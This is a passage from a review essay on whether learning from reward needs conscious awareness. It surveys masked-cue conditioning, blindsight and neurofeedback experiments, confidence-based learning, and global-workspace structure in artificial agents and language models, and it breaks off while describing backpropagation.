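Another study using masked symbols, *Unconscious learning of likes and dislikes is persistent, resilient, and reconsolidates*, also reported learning. But several later experiments found none. Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018), in *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, varied how visible the cues were. They showed 29 people masked pictures of everyday objects and added random speckle, adjusted to each person's eyesight.

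| Visibility of the picture | Risk taken on winning pictures | Risk taken on losing pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Identified about half the time | 87% | 27% |
| 1.5 times as much speckle | 67% | 36% |
| Twice as much speckle | 50% | 41% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, although people could still identify those pictures slightly better than chance. Reber and colleagues then fitted a line for each person relating learning to the ability to identify the pictures. At zero ability, the average line predicted a learning d′ of −0.09, not significantly different from 0. When the researchers instead used people's own reports of how often they had seen the pictures, the line predicted no learning even for people who reported seeing them a few times.

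*Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments. The first was a more sensitive version of the 2008 task. In the second, the cue stayed on while people responded and received the outcome, so there was no delay between cue and outcome. The researchers kept the cue out of awareness by continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye hide a picture shown to the other. They also replaced money with a primary reward, which people value without having to learn to. Both experiments gave evidence that people did not learn.

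Feelings and choices can diverge, so the body might respond to a cue's value before behaviour does. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022) looked for this in the heartbeat, which normally slows more after bad feedback than after good. On each of 120 trials, people gambled on a masked symbol, saw any gain or loss, judged whether the symbol was symmetrical, and said whether they had any confidence in that judgement, even a hunch. The researchers classed a trial as aware if the judgement was correct and made with any confidence.

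The researchers excluded the aware trials, about 17 per cent of the total, and nine people who had too many of them. The remaining 27 people had a learning d′ of 0.07, with a Bayes factor of 0.266. This means the data were almost four times as likely if people had not learned as if they had learned by roughly the amount seen in 2008. By convention, a Bayes factor above 3 here is evidence of learning, and one below 1/3 is evidence of no learning.

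On unaware trials, the heart responded the same way to gains and losses. On aware trials, the gap between heartbeats just after the feedback was about 23 milliseconds longer for a loss than for a gain. Skora and colleagues take this to mean that the brain can't compare an outcome with an expectation unless the person saw the cue. But the aware trials gave no clear evidence of learning (d′ −0.08, Bayes factor 0.945), so the heartbeat difference may not reflect learned expectations.

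The same group later ran a registered replication of the 2008 experiment, meaning that they committed to a method and analysis before collecting the data. FORRT's *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists this 2023 study as a failed replication and quotes its conclusion that there was "evidence for absence of unconscious learning".

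These results cast doubt on the view that human reinforcement learning can proceed without awareness of the cue. Dehaene and colleagues accepted that view in 2017, before most of the failures to find such learning. The failures come mainly from one research group, but Reber and colleagues worked independently of it.

### Who counts as unaware?

People in the successful experiments may have learned consciously if they saw a little of the cues. The 2008 visibility test could have missed this because it had only 120 trials, compared with 360 in the learning task. Someone who can truly tell the symbols apart 55 per cent of the time would get the 71 correct answers needed to score significantly above chance only about one time in five. Otherwise, the researchers would class her as unaware.

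The researchers also reported that people who scored higher on the visibility test did not win significantly more money. The correlation was 0.26, but with only 20 people the true value could plausibly lie between about −0.2 and 0.6. Reber and colleagues add that the 2008 study used a stricter statistical standard for detecting awareness than for detecting learning. The small number of trials is a more serious problem than this difference, which mattered little because the average visibility score was nowhere near significance by either standard.

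The timing of the visibility test also matters. Pessiglione and colleagues tested visibility before and after the learning task. Mastropasqua and Turatto tested it only afterwards, because they reasoned that practice would by then have made the arrows easier to see. Neither approach shows what someone saw on a particular trial. A person who glimpsed the symbol on 17 per cent of 120 trials would have had about 20 chances to learn consciously, yet could still do badly on a later test. Pessiglione and colleagues' 2008 test also required people to remember one flash for three seconds and compare it with another, so they might have failed it despite seeing part of each symbol.

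Asking people after every trial catches such glimpses but can change the task. *Progressing, not regressing* (Yaron, Zeevi and colleagues, 2023) points out that if researchers adjust visibility during an experiment, some trials must be conscious, and these may affect the unconscious ones. Repeated questions about symmetry could also encourage people to search for the symbol instead of following their intuition, which might hide a weak unconscious effect.

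*Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) explains a further problem with sorting people by awareness. Any test score combines a person's true ability with random error. If researchers keep only those who scored at or below chance on the awareness test, they keep some people who saw the cues but were unlucky. That bad luck doesn't carry over to the learning task, so on average these people still learn, and their learning scores move back towards those of the whole group. This effect is called regression to the mean.

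Shanks simulated 200 people whose awareness and performance scores were only weakly related. Performance scores averaged 101, where 0 meant no effect. People with awareness scores of 0 or less still averaged 64. A researcher could mistake this for strong unconscious processing, although the simulation didn't include a separate unconscious process.

Regression to the mean can create false evidence of unconscious learning, so it is a concern for the experiments that found learning after dropping people who had seen the cues. Those experiments dropped only a few people, though, so it probably explains at most part of their results. It can't explain why Skora's group found no learning, because misclassified aware trials would have made learning more likely to appear. The objection that someone might see a fragment of a symbol without being able to judge its symmetry can't explain that result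 either, because seeing fragments would also have made learning more likely to appear.

Yaron and colleagues accept Shanks's criticism but think researchers can deal with it statistically. Their method simulates how large an apparent unconscious effect would be if it came entirely from aware people whom the test had misclassified, then checks whether the observed effect is larger. They also warn against dismissing an awareness test because its two halves give inconsistent results. If nobody can see the cues, everyone is guessing, so the test has no real differences between people to measure consistently.

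Similar doubts apply to the claim by Skora's group that people can learn plain associations without awareness, even though they can't learn which action is rewarded. In one study the group cites, researchers trained people to blink at a sound that came before a puff of air. Shanks uses the same study to illustrate the sorting method he criticises, because the researchers classed people as unaware if they answered 12 or fewer of 17 questions correctly. The evidence for a contrast between simple and instrumental learning may therefore be weaker than it seems.

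### An absent effect or an undetected one?

A non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the experiment was too small to detect one. The table compares the learning scores, with approximate 95 per cent ranges calculated from the published averages and errors.

| Experiment | People analysed | Learning d′ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastropasqua and Turatto, attention on the arrow | 21 | 0.45 | 0.17 to 0.73 |
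| Mastropasqua and Turatto, attention diverted | 22 | −0.02 | −0.09 to 0.06 |
| Reber and colleagues, predicted at zero visibility | 29 | −0.09 | −0.47 to 0.29 |
| Skora and colleagues, 2022 | 27 | 0.07 | −0.09 to 0.23 |

Skora's group estimated the 2008 effect at about 0.7, but the later failures make an effect that large very doubtful. A d′ of 0.15 would fit all of those failures except the experiment with diverted attention, and would be just below the range for the successful experiment. Someone with that score might take the risk on 53 per cent of winning symbols and 47 per cent of losing ones. An effect this small would have little practical use, but it would still refute the claim that learning without access to the cue is impossible.

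Bayes factors help distinguish an absent effect from an undetected one, but they depend on how large an effect the researchers expected. The evidence against learning in the 2022 study holds only if the expected d′ was at least 0.6. With an expected d′ of 0.45, the value Mastropasqua and Turatto found, the result would have been inconclusive.

*Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding* (Skora, Scott and Jocham, 2024) provides stronger evidence. Both pressing and holding back now led to a gain or a loss, so every choice was informative. People learned very well when the symbols were visible, with a d′ of 2.90, but their d′ was 0.03 when the symbols were masked. The Bayes factor for masked symbols was 0.06, which counts against any expected effect of 0.32 or more.

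The researchers then masked the symbols that people had already learned while seeing them, and performance fell to chance (d′ = −0.26). Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, found the same with trained habits. Their 75 participants had 400 training trials in which symbols signalled whether to take or leave an ice cream. When the researchers changed which ice creams were valuable, people who could see the symbols tended to keep making the old responses. Masked symbols triggered neither the old responses nor the new ones.

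These results make failed credit assignment a less likely explanation. Skora, Scott and Jocham suggest that signals from a masked symbol may not reach the visual areas that send input to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to link outcomes to choices. This could explain why people don't learn about masked symbols, but in the later tests people had already learned the symbols' values and still couldn't use them. The simplest explanation for both failures is that too little information about the symbol reached the systems that guide choice. Conscious access might carry that information, or the masks might have weakened the signal for both conscious and unconscious processes.

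Both groups tried to avoid weakening the cue too much. Skora's group used pale symbols so that they could stay on the screen longer, for about a quarter of a second on average in their 2024 study. They also note that people learned simple associations under similar masking in other work. Reber and colleagues argue that their speckle left most of the picture intact. A more convincing check would show, in the same people and with the same display, that the masked symbol affects some simpler response but can't guide a choice. The neurofeedback experiments mentioned earlier don't use masked cues.

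Delay is a less convincing explanation for the failures. About two seconds separated the symbol from the outcome in the 2022 study, but removing the delay in 2021 didn't produce learning. Information about an unseen stimulus may also last that long. *Replicating the unconscious working memory effect* (Vadillo, Soto and colleagues) tested whether 531 people in 19 laboratories could judge, after two seconds, which way a hidden striped pattern had turned. The results supported unconscious working memory. Shanks was one of the researchers, so the finding doesn't come only from people already sympathetic to the idea.

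### What people could still see

The 2008 task hid the cue but showed people the outcome, with a coin for a win and a crossed-out coin for a loss. The screen also displayed whether they had pressed the button. They therefore had conscious access to what they had done and what happened next, which is the information in Fitch's proposed report to the whole brain. Even a perfect replication would show only that people can learn from the symbol without consciously seeing it. That would be compatible with Fitch's view, because the report could have trained unconscious processes that had registered the symbol.

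Credit assignment may have continued despite these failures. In the 2024 experiment, people who couldn't see the symbols tended to repeat a response that had just won, doing so 56 to 60 per cent of the time, although the evidence was clear in only one of the three masked stages. This habit didn't help them, because the next symbol was unrelated to the last one. They seem to have credited the response, which they knew about, instead of the symbol that had made it pay. Pessiglione and colleagues had suggested that deliberate strategies of this kind could interfere with unconscious learning, and might explain why their own participants never did better than 63 per cent.

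## Reward learning about things people do not notice

The masked-symbol experiments hid only the cue. Learning from reward can involve a cue, an action, a reward and a rule that connects them, and researchers have found ways to hide each of these. Participants still learned in several of these experiments, which raises the question of whether any one element has to be consciously accessible.

### Unseen images and drops of water

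In 2009, Aaron Seitz, Dongho Kim and Takeo Watanabe tested whether reward could improve people's perception of images they never consciously saw. Volunteers went without food and drink for five hours, then looked at a central spot on a screen while a tube occasionally dripped water into their mouths (Medical Xpress, 2009). Continuous flash suppression, which Skora's group later used to hide cues, kept the volunteers from consciously seeing the images shown with the water. They had no task, yet they became better at discriminating those images.

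*It was nice not seeing you* (Jessup and O'Doherty, 2009) describes this result as a challenge to the view that perceptual learning needs awareness and focused attention. But the experiment changed how well people could see an image, not what they chose to do. A reward signal could produce this improvement by strengthening whichever visual connections had just been active, much as eligibility traces allow, without any estimate of the image's value.

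*Dual mechanisms governing reward-driven perceptual learning* (Kim, Ling and colleagues, 2015) describes an earlier experiment in which people did a demanding task at the centre of a screen while dots moved around the edge. Only 5 per cent of the dots moved in a consistent direction, too few for people to detect. Yet after training, people were more sensitive to that direction when 10 per cent of the dots moved that way. Follow-up studies found such learning only when the motion coincided with a central target that the person recognised. One explanation is that success produces an internal reward signal that spreads through the brain. *Monetary Reward Modulates Task-Irrelevant Perceptual Learning for Invisible Stimuli* (Pascucci, Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) tested this by attaching high or low payments to the central targets. People improved more on the invisible stimuli when the targets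 were high-value, although they received the money only at the end.

When people learn from pairing alone, they can credit a stimulus that does not predict reward. In another experiment that Kim and colleagues describe, thirsty people passively viewed patterns tilted at three angles. Water came with the patterns 80, 50 or 20 per cent of the time, against a background rate of 50 per cent. Subtracting the background rate gives contingencies of 0.3, 0 and −0.3, so the 50 per cent pattern did not predict whether water would come. People still improved on both the 80 and 50 per cent patterns. When other people had to press a key to get water at the same three rates, they improved only on the 80 per cent pattern.

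Kim and colleagues attribute the more selective learning to conscious estimation of the odds. But people had a task in only one of the two experiments, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of awareness. A simple learner that already expected water half the time could also ignore the middle pattern without conscious reasoning, because its average prediction error for that pattern would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

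### A twitch nobody noticed

Hefferline, Keenan and Harford (1959), in *Escape and Avoidance Conditioning in Human Subjects*, instead studied an action that people did not notice. They attached electrodes to each person's left hand and amplified the muscles' electrical activity a million times. For each person, they chose a thumb twitch that measured 1 to 3 microvolts, was too small to see, and occurred no more than once every minute or two.

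The person listened to music through earphones. After ten minutes, the experimenter added an unpleasantly loud hum. Each suitable twitch stopped the hum for 15 seconds, or delayed its return by 15 seconds if it was already off. This phase lasted an hour, with a short break. Of the 24 adults who took part, 12 provided usable records, three in each of four groups:

- The first group believed the study was about the effect of noise on body tension. All three twitched more often as the session went on. Afterwards they seemed astounded to learn that they had controlled the hum.
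- The second group knew that some tiny response controlled the hum, but not which one. All three twitched more often. Two soon gave up looking for the response, and the third believed he or she had found it.
- The third group knew that the response was a thumb twitch. Only one person showed learning. The other two made so many deliberate twitches that the small ones had little chance to occur.
- The fourth group also had a meter showing their muscle activity for the first half-hour. They stopped or delayed the hum far more often than the others, even after the experimenters removed the meter.

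The person who claimed to have found the response described rowing gently with both hands, wriggling both ankles, moving the jaw slightly to the left, breathing out and waiting. This person consciously credited the wrong movements even as the correct response became more frequent.

ABAI's *Out of Sight, Out of Mind*, a 2025 blog post from an association of behaviour analysts, concludes that awareness added nothing because all four groups performed similarly. The original results don't support this. Knowing about the thumb seems to have hindered two people, and seeing the meter helped three. The groups were also tiny, and the experimenter identified the twitches by eye and pressed a key to stop the hum. Muscle tension caused by the hum is less likely to explain the twitches, because ABAI reports that they became less frequent in the last ten minutes of noise, when the hum played continuously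 whatever the person did.

Decoded neurofeedback rewards brain activity instead of muscle activity. While a person lies in a scanner, a program compares activity in one brain region with a target pattern and displays a score. The person earns money by raising the score, without knowing what the pattern represents. *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence* (Cortese, Lau and Kawato, 2020) reports that in more than 97 per cent of cases in earlier experiments, people were unaware of the content and purpose of the manipulation. However, someone can be unaware of what a pattern means while deliberately doing something that produces it, such as imagining a beach. Like the person with the rowing movements, they may have conscious access to an action but misunderstand which part of it earns the reward.

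### Betting on a hidden brain state

In their own experiment, Cortese and colleagues used a brain pattern as the cue. They first scanned 18 people who were watching dots move left or right, and trained software to tell the two directions apart from brain activity. The software used the visual cortex in nine people and the prefrontal cortex in the other nine. The main task began a week later. On each trial:

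1. The software classified brain activity from just before the dots appeared as "left" or "right".
2. The person watched dots that moved at random for eight seconds.
3. The person judged the direction anyway and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.
4. The person gambled on option A or B. One option paid 30 yen with a probability of 0.8 and the other with a probability of 0.2. The brain state determined which was which.

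The participants knew only that they should try to win as much as possible. In the first session, they chose the better option 52.4 per cent of the time, which was not significantly above chance. In the second, they chose it 53.9 per cent of the time, which was significantly above chance. Their judgements of direction did not differ significantly from chance. In a third session, the dots gradually began to move in the direction that the software detected. Sixteen of the 18 people then worked out the rule, and the group chose the better option 71 per cent of the time.

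The second-session effect is very small. People completed about 134 trials, so 53.9 per cent means about five more good choices than guessing would give. Each good choice raises the chance of payment by 0.6, so the gain is about three payments, or 90 yen.

To find out whether people were learning about the brain state, Cortese and colleagues compared two models. One stores a value for each option in each state and updates it by the same rule that Pessiglione and colleagues used for masked symbols. Suppose a person wins with A in the "left" state, the learning rate is 0.1 and all values start at 0.5. The value of A in that state rises to 0.55, while its value in the "right" state stays at 0.5. The other model ignores the state, so A has a single value, which rises to 0.55 in both states. Because people would detect their brain state imperfectly, the researchers let the model that tracks the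 state update the wrong one on some trials. This model fitted 14 of the 18 people better than the other did in the second session, but only nine in the first.

Participants could have scored above chance simply by favouring one action, because the software classified more trials as one state than the other. If 55 per cent were "left", a person who always chose A would be right 55 per cent of the time without detecting any brain state, which is better than the participants did. Cortese and colleagues argue against this explanation because people with a larger imbalance did not perform better. But the imbalance favoured the same state in both sessions for 17 of the 18 people, and the researchers accept that some learning about it could have carried over. The experiment is therefore only suggestive evidence of unconscious credit assignment.

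### Monkeys with damaged visual cortex

Monkeys without the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain have a condition much like human blindsight. According to Yoshida, Hafed and Isa (2017), in *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys*, these monkeys can locate a stimulus in the affected part of the visual field when they have to choose a location, but fail to report the same stimulus when they have to indicate whether anything appeared.

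In *Emergence of visually-evoked reward expectation signals in dopamine neurons*, Takakuwa, Kato and colleagues (2017) trained such monkeys to associate a cue in one location with 0.17 ml of juice and a cue in another with 0.06 ml. After 12 days of about 200 trials each, the monkeys licked more in anticipation of the large reward, even when the cues appeared in the affected field. When the researchers swapped the cues, the licking gradually changed to match.

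The researchers also recorded 24 probable dopamine neurons, which fired more after the cue for the large reward. This difference emerged 122 milliseconds after a cue in the affected field, compared with 112 milliseconds in the intact field. The information seems to have travelled through the superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain. When the researchers silenced the relevant part of it while recording from five of the neurons, the response to the cue almost disappeared and the juice began to produce a burst, as the reward prediction error formula predicts when a reward becomes unexpected. In animals with an intact visual cortex, information can also take a cortical route. *Cortical visual processing evokes short-latency reward-predicting cue responses* (Takakuwa, Redgrave and Isa, 2018) studied this route in the same monkeys.

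In the previous experiment, the juice arrived whatever the monkeys did, so it doesn't show that they could learn an action. In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys* (2021), Kato, Zeghbib and colleagues had two monkeys search a blank screen for an unmarked target area. After a monkey's gaze rested there for 30 milliseconds, a rectangle appeared at the edge of the screen, and juice followed two seconds later if the monkey kept looking long enough. The monkeys already knew that the rectangle meant juice.

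The monkeys got significantly faster at finding the target during 12 of 15 sessions with the rectangle in the affected field and during all 20 sessions with it in the intact field. When the researchers removed the rectangle but still gave the juice, the monkeys didn't learn. Learning therefore required the immediate visual signal, although that signal had gained its value from the juice.

The monkeys usually stopped searching when the rectangle appeared in the intact field but continued when it appeared in the affected one. Kato and colleagues infer that the monkeys were unaware of the signal in the affected field or unsure about it. The monkeys also learned inefficiently. Instead of looking straight at the target, they often looked first at the place from which they had made their last successful eye movement, then repeated that movement. They did this with both fields. We would expect this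 behavior if a reward signal strengthened whatever had just happened.

There are two reasons for some caution about these results. The analysis covered 15 of 32 sessions with the affected field and 20 of 26 with the intact one, because the others didn't meet the researchers' criteria. Being unsure about a signal is also different from having no conscious access to it.

People can apparently learn from unseen signs of reward too. *How Does Awareness Modulate Goal-Directed and Stimulus-Driven Shifts of Attention* (Bourgeois, Neveu and Vuilleumier, 2016) reports that a visible symbol attracted more attention during a visual search after it had been repeatedly paired with a hidden sign of money.

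### Which elements have to be accessible?

| Experiment | Cue | Action | Reward | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen images with water | Hidden | None needed | Accessible | Hidden |
| Thumb twitch, first group | Hum accessible | Hidden | Accessible | Hidden |
| Decoded neurofeedback | None needed | Brain pattern hidden, deliberate strategy accessible | Accessible | Hidden |
| Hidden brain state, first two sessions | Apparently hidden | Accessible | Accessible | Hidden |
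| Monkeys and cues for juice, affected field | Probably hidden | None needed | Accessible | Unknown |
| Monkeys searching the screen, affected field | None needed | Unknown | Rectangle probably hidden, juice accessible | Unknown |
| Symbols with hidden money | Accessible | None needed | Hidden | Hidden |

The claim that learning from reward requires conscious access to every element is very hard to defend. The thumb experiment is evidence against it for actions and rules, and the work with unseen images is evidence against it for cues. Each experiment has weaknesses, but someone defending the claim would have to find a separate flaw in every one.

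A weaker claim is that only the reward must be consciously accessible. Most experiments in the table fit this claim, since people tasted the water, noticed when the hum stopped and saw their payments. Conscious access to the outcome might release a signal that trains unconscious processes, an idea close to Fitch's proposal but without its requirement that the action be reported. But most of these experiments never hid the reward, so they can't show that access to it was necessary.

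The results with the monkeys' rectangle and the hidden signs of money test the weaker claim more directly, and both count against it. A defender can reply that each stimulus only signaled reward and got its value from juice or money that the learner had consciously enjoyed before. This reply keeps the claim but places conscious access at an earlier stage of learning.

Some evidence suggests that even this earlier access isn't always necessary. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?* (Mason and Lavery, 2022) reviews research on which responses animals and people can make without awareness. In some studies, animals learned to avoid a flavour although researchers made them ill while they were under anaesthetic. This resembles the forager's mushroom, except that the animal is unconscious when the illness begins. But if the illness outlasted the anaesthetic, the animals may have felt it on waking.

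In a clearer case, rats whose spinal cord no longer connects to the brain can learn to hold up a hind leg for longer to avoid shocks to the foot. The brain receives no signal from the leg, so a workspace in the brain can't link the movement to the shock. But the rats only modify a reflex they already had. Mason and Lavery consider it uncertain whether any animal or person can learn an arbitrary new action without awareness. But they cite an experiment in which people learned to adjust the temperature of a surface under their hand in response to changes in heat, whether or not they could report those changes.

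### Habits and goals

Perhaps only some kinds of reward learning need conscious access. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed actions, which change when the value of their outcome changes, from habits, which change only after the person experiences the results again.

Suppose a forager has learned that turning left at a stream leads to mushrooms eight times in ten, and that the mushrooms are worth 10, so turning left is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. One evening the mushrooms make her so ill that their value falls to −10. If the turn is goal-directed, she recalculates its value as 0.8 × (−10) = −8 and goes right the next morning. If the turn is a habit, its stored value is still 8, so she goes left.

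None of the experiments in the table changed the outcome's value after training, so they don't show goal-directed learning. A better test would be to reward a thirsty person's unnoticed twitches with water, let the person drink until no longer thirsty, and then count the twitches without giving any more water. If the twitches immediately became less frequent than in people who were still thirsty, twitching would depend on the current value of water.

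The need for awareness seems to depend less on whether an action is habitual or goal-directed than on whether the learner has to use a hidden cue to choose between actions. Even habits may need awareness, since masked symbols in the study by Höhmann and colleagues didn't trigger habits that people had learned with visible ones. A reward signal can make an unnoticed twitch more frequent by strengthening what was active just before the signal. In the masked-cue experiments, by contrast, people had to use information about a symbol they couldn't see to select the right response, and in most of these experiments they failed. The experiment with hidden brain states also required this kind of selection, and its effect was tiny.

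A reward can affect effort even when people don't consciously see it. *When unconscious rewards boost cognitive task performance inefficiently* (2012) describes experiments in which people squeezed a handgrip harder for a more valuable coin, even when the coin appeared too briefly to see. Similar incentives improved performance on memory tasks. Mason and Lavery also cite a study in which people with a history of opioid addiction pressed a lever for doses of morphine so small that they said they couldn't feel them.

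In the handgrip experiment, a valuable coin might have energised whatever participants were doing, without any learning about which action earned it, because they already knew what to do and why. Their behaviour may therefore not have been goal-directed, even though it changed with the value of the outcome. The 2012 paper supports this interpretation. It tested whether people could combine a coin's value with information about whether they could win it. When coins were clearly visible, valuable ones improved performance only if people could win them, but when coins were shown very briefly, valuable ones improved performance even if people couldn't. Conscious access seems to have helped people combine two facts about a reward, as the forager must when she recalculates the value of turning left.

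### Does confidence teach?

Confidence could help to assign credit even when the learner can't identify what the credit belongs to. *Metacognitive resources for adaptive learning* (Cortese, 2021) reviews several ways this might work. For example, a learner could make smaller updates when it is already confident, or spread an update over several possible situations when it is unsure which one it is in. Suppose the forager is 60 per cent sure that the mushroom that made her ill was one species and 40 per cent sure it was a similar one. With an error of −10 and a learning rate of 0.1, she could lower the value of the first by 0.6 and the second by 0.4, instead of lowering one of them by 1.

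Confidence can also replace missing feedback. *The value of confidence*, a study of choices between stimuli with different values, found that people became more confident and more consistent during phases without feedback. The best model used a confidence prediction error, which is current confidence minus an average of earlier confidence. If someone is 80 per cent confident in a choice and the average is 60, the error is +20 and the choice becomes more likely next time. *Distinct basal ganglia contributions to learning from implicit and explicit value signals* calls this use of confidence "implicit feedback". Learning this way can also reinforce confident mistakes.

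In the hidden-state experiment, confidence was unrelated to choosing the better option in the first session. In the second, people chose the better option more often when they were more confident, by about five percentage points for each step on the confidence scale. Confident choices also led to smaller reward prediction errors. People whose confidence had matched their accuracy more closely a week earlier tended to have higher minimum performance in the first two sessions (a correlation of 0.56). Other people, who received the same sequences of trials but whose brain activity did not determine them, didn't show the link between confidence and better choices.

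Metacognitive theories predict this kind of connection. *Hierarchical modular reinforcement learning for metacognition* (Kawato, 2022) uses the cognitive reality monitoring network to explain how brains with billions of neurons learn new behaviour within tens or hundreds of trials. Monitoring one's own processing could make such fast learning possible if it narrows down which brain states matter. This could work even if the person never learns what those states are, which counts against versions of the hypothesis that require conscious access to whatever gets the credit.

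The evidence doesn't show that confidence itself can work unconsciously, though. People rated their confidence before every gamble, so they had access to it and might have used it deliberately. The link between confidence and success also casts doubt on whether the brain state was fully hidden. Skora's group counted a trial as aware if the person judged correctly with any confidence, and some of the successful trials here would meet that standard. A person might have had a faint impression of leftward movement, felt slightly surer than usual and gambled accordingly. Cortese and colleagues reply that people in other studies could track their own performance while claiming to be unaware of the stimuli or the rule, but that argument depends on how well those studies measured awareness.

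It is also unclear whether confidence guided the learning or rose because the brain had already found the relevant state. Cortese and colleagues favour the first interpretation, partly because people's metacognitive ability, measured a week earlier, predicted their performance. But they acknowledge that they did not manipulate confidence or performance. If researchers could raise or lower people's confidence without changing the information about the hidden state, they could test whether confidence affects learning.

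## Artificial systems with a shared workspace

Researchers can build an artificial agent with and without a shared workspace and compare the two versions. This approximates an experiment they can't do in people, which is to remove conscious access and leave everything else unchanged. They can also trace exactly how the agent learns. Such systems therefore help answer whether a workspace improves learning from reward, and whether the workspace itself assigns the credit.

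### Agents built around a workspace

In *Design and evaluation of a global workspace agent*, Dossa, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2024) built an agent that searches realistic 3D models of buildings for an object that makes a sound, such as a dripping sink. The sound may stop early, so the agent has to combine its memory of the sound with what its camera shows. One module processes images and another processes sound. An attention mechanism controls how much of each module's output enters a small working memory, which serves as the workspace. The workspace broadcasts its contents to both modules at the next step. The researchers compared this agent with one that had similar modules and a working memory but no attention mechanism or broadcast.

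The workspace agent found the object about 80 per cent of the time at four of the five memory sizes tested. The other agent was less reliable and caught up only when its memory was larger. The workspace therefore helped when memory was scarce, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the attention and the broadcast.

Dossa and colleagues trained both agents to imitate a program that already had the solution, using 500,000 recorded steps. They used imitation instead of reward because an earlier agent trained on reward had succeeded only about 25 per cent of the time. Each recorded step came with the correct action, so the agents did not have to work out which earlier choice had led to a later outcome.

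The same limitation applies to Phua (2025), who removed parts of trained agents in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* These agents moved around a small grid, received two cues and had to report them later. Performance on measures of access stayed similar when the workspace had fewer than its original four slots, but collapsed when it had none. Phua had wired the agents so that the cues could reach the rest of the system only through the workspace, so some collapse was inevitable.

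Phua's other results bear more on credit assignment. Some of the agents had a self-model, a component that monitored the workspace and produced a confidence rating. Removing it barely changed their accuracy, which fell from 88.5 to 88.2 per cent. But the chance that an agent was more confident on a correct trial than on an incorrect one fell from 92 to 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. A trained agent can therefore perform well without monitoring itself. The experiment can't show whether monitoring helps an agent learn, because the agents had learned by imitating a program that had the right answers, and Phua removed the self-model only after training.

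Phua also found that adding noise to the workspace badly disrupted agents without a self-model, because the broadcast spread the noise. A workspace that distributed credit could spread errors in credit assignment in the same way.

Other agents do learn from reward, and a workspace can help them by putting different kinds of input into a common format. *Zero-shot cross-modal transfer of Reinforcement Learning policies through a Global Workspace* (2024) describes agents that could receive either camera images or a list of numbers representing themselves and their surroundings. After learning to act on one kind of input, they could act on the other without further training. Similarly, a forager with such a workspace who had learned to avoid a mushroom when they saw it might also avoid it when they smelled it in the dark, without falling ill again.

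This benefit doesn't require the workspace to assign any credit. In *Multimodal Dreaming* (2025), the workspace first learns to represent the environment from a collection of observations. Two other components then learn by interacting with the environment and receiving rewards. One predicts what will happen next, and the other chooses and evaluates actions. These components attach values to descriptions that the workspace learned before the reward learning began.

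*Hypothesis on the Functional Advantages of the Selection-Broadcast Cycle Structure* (Nakanishi, Baba and colleagues, 2025) makes a theoretical case for a larger role. It argues that the main advantage of a workspace comes from repeatedly selecting a message and broadcasting it, which lets a system use its modules in any order. Two modules can be used in eight possible orders over three steps. A fixed branching structure covering all eight would need 14 copies of the modules (2 + 4 + 8), whereas a loop needs only the original two. The cycle also lets urgent new information interrupt what the system is doing.

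Their third proposed benefit is the most relevant to learning. A memory module receives every broadcast, so it can store the sequence. When the first message recurs, the module can supply the later ones directly, which might reduce three cycles to two. This record would also help a system look back for a failed step, much like the record kept by Bach's conductor. But a list of past broadcasts doesn't show which one caused the failure, and it omits anything that influenced the action without being broadcast.

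### Workspace-like structure in language models

Engineers designed the workspaces in the systems above. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that Anthropic had not designed to have a workspace. Dehaene and Naccache point out that its training did not explicitly promote one either, and suggest that it emerged because it is useful for flexible planning.

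A language model processes text through a series of layers. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in activity would affect the model's tendency to produce each word, immediately or later, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. This gave them a pattern of activity for each word. They use the term "J-space" for the set of states that combine a few of these patterns. About 25 patterns are typically active at once, and they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

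When the model had to give the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, the model read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". It then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Reporting and reasoning thus depended on the J-space, but routine continuation did not.

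One of their tests resembles learning from reward. The prompt listed past choices between A and B, ending with A, and told the model that the latest outcome had made it either happy or sad. The model had to consider whether to repeat its choice or switch. Patterns for words such as "repeat" appeared in the J-space after a happy outcome, and patterns for words such as "switch" appeared after a sad one. When the researchers swapped these patterns, the model's choice flipped in both cases.

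This is good evidence that the J-space can turn an outcome into the next choice, which supports the selection claim for this model. It is much weaker evidence for the credit claim, because the prompt gave both strategies and the question was only about the previous choice, so the model didn't have to work out what deserved the credit. The model's connections also stayed the same, so it would not retain what it learned in a new conversation.

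The J-space differs from the workspace in Baars's theory in other ways. Gurnee and colleagues didn't identify separate modules competing to enter it, and its contents spread from earlier layers to later ones in a single pass instead of returning to the modules that produced them.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the method to models that process both images and text. They found that the question affects which information becomes accessible, so asking about the colour of a bicycle makes its colour more accessible than its identity. They also examined a model at several stages of learning to connect images with words. Concepts could be read from its internal activity early in training, but the model could reliably select the relevant ones only later.

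Training was already improving the right connections before selective access to the contents of images became reliable, so this credit assignment can't have required reliable selective access. But the language component might already have had some workspace-like structure, so the result doesn't show that learning began without any workspace.

### Credit from outside the network

Most of these systems learn through a training procedure that isn't part of the agent:

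1. The network processes an example and produces an output.
2. The procedure measures the error by comparing the output with a target. In reinforcement learning, it uses the rewards received instead.
3. Backpropagation calculates the gradient, which shows how much a small change in each connection would change the error.
4. The procedure adjusts each connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

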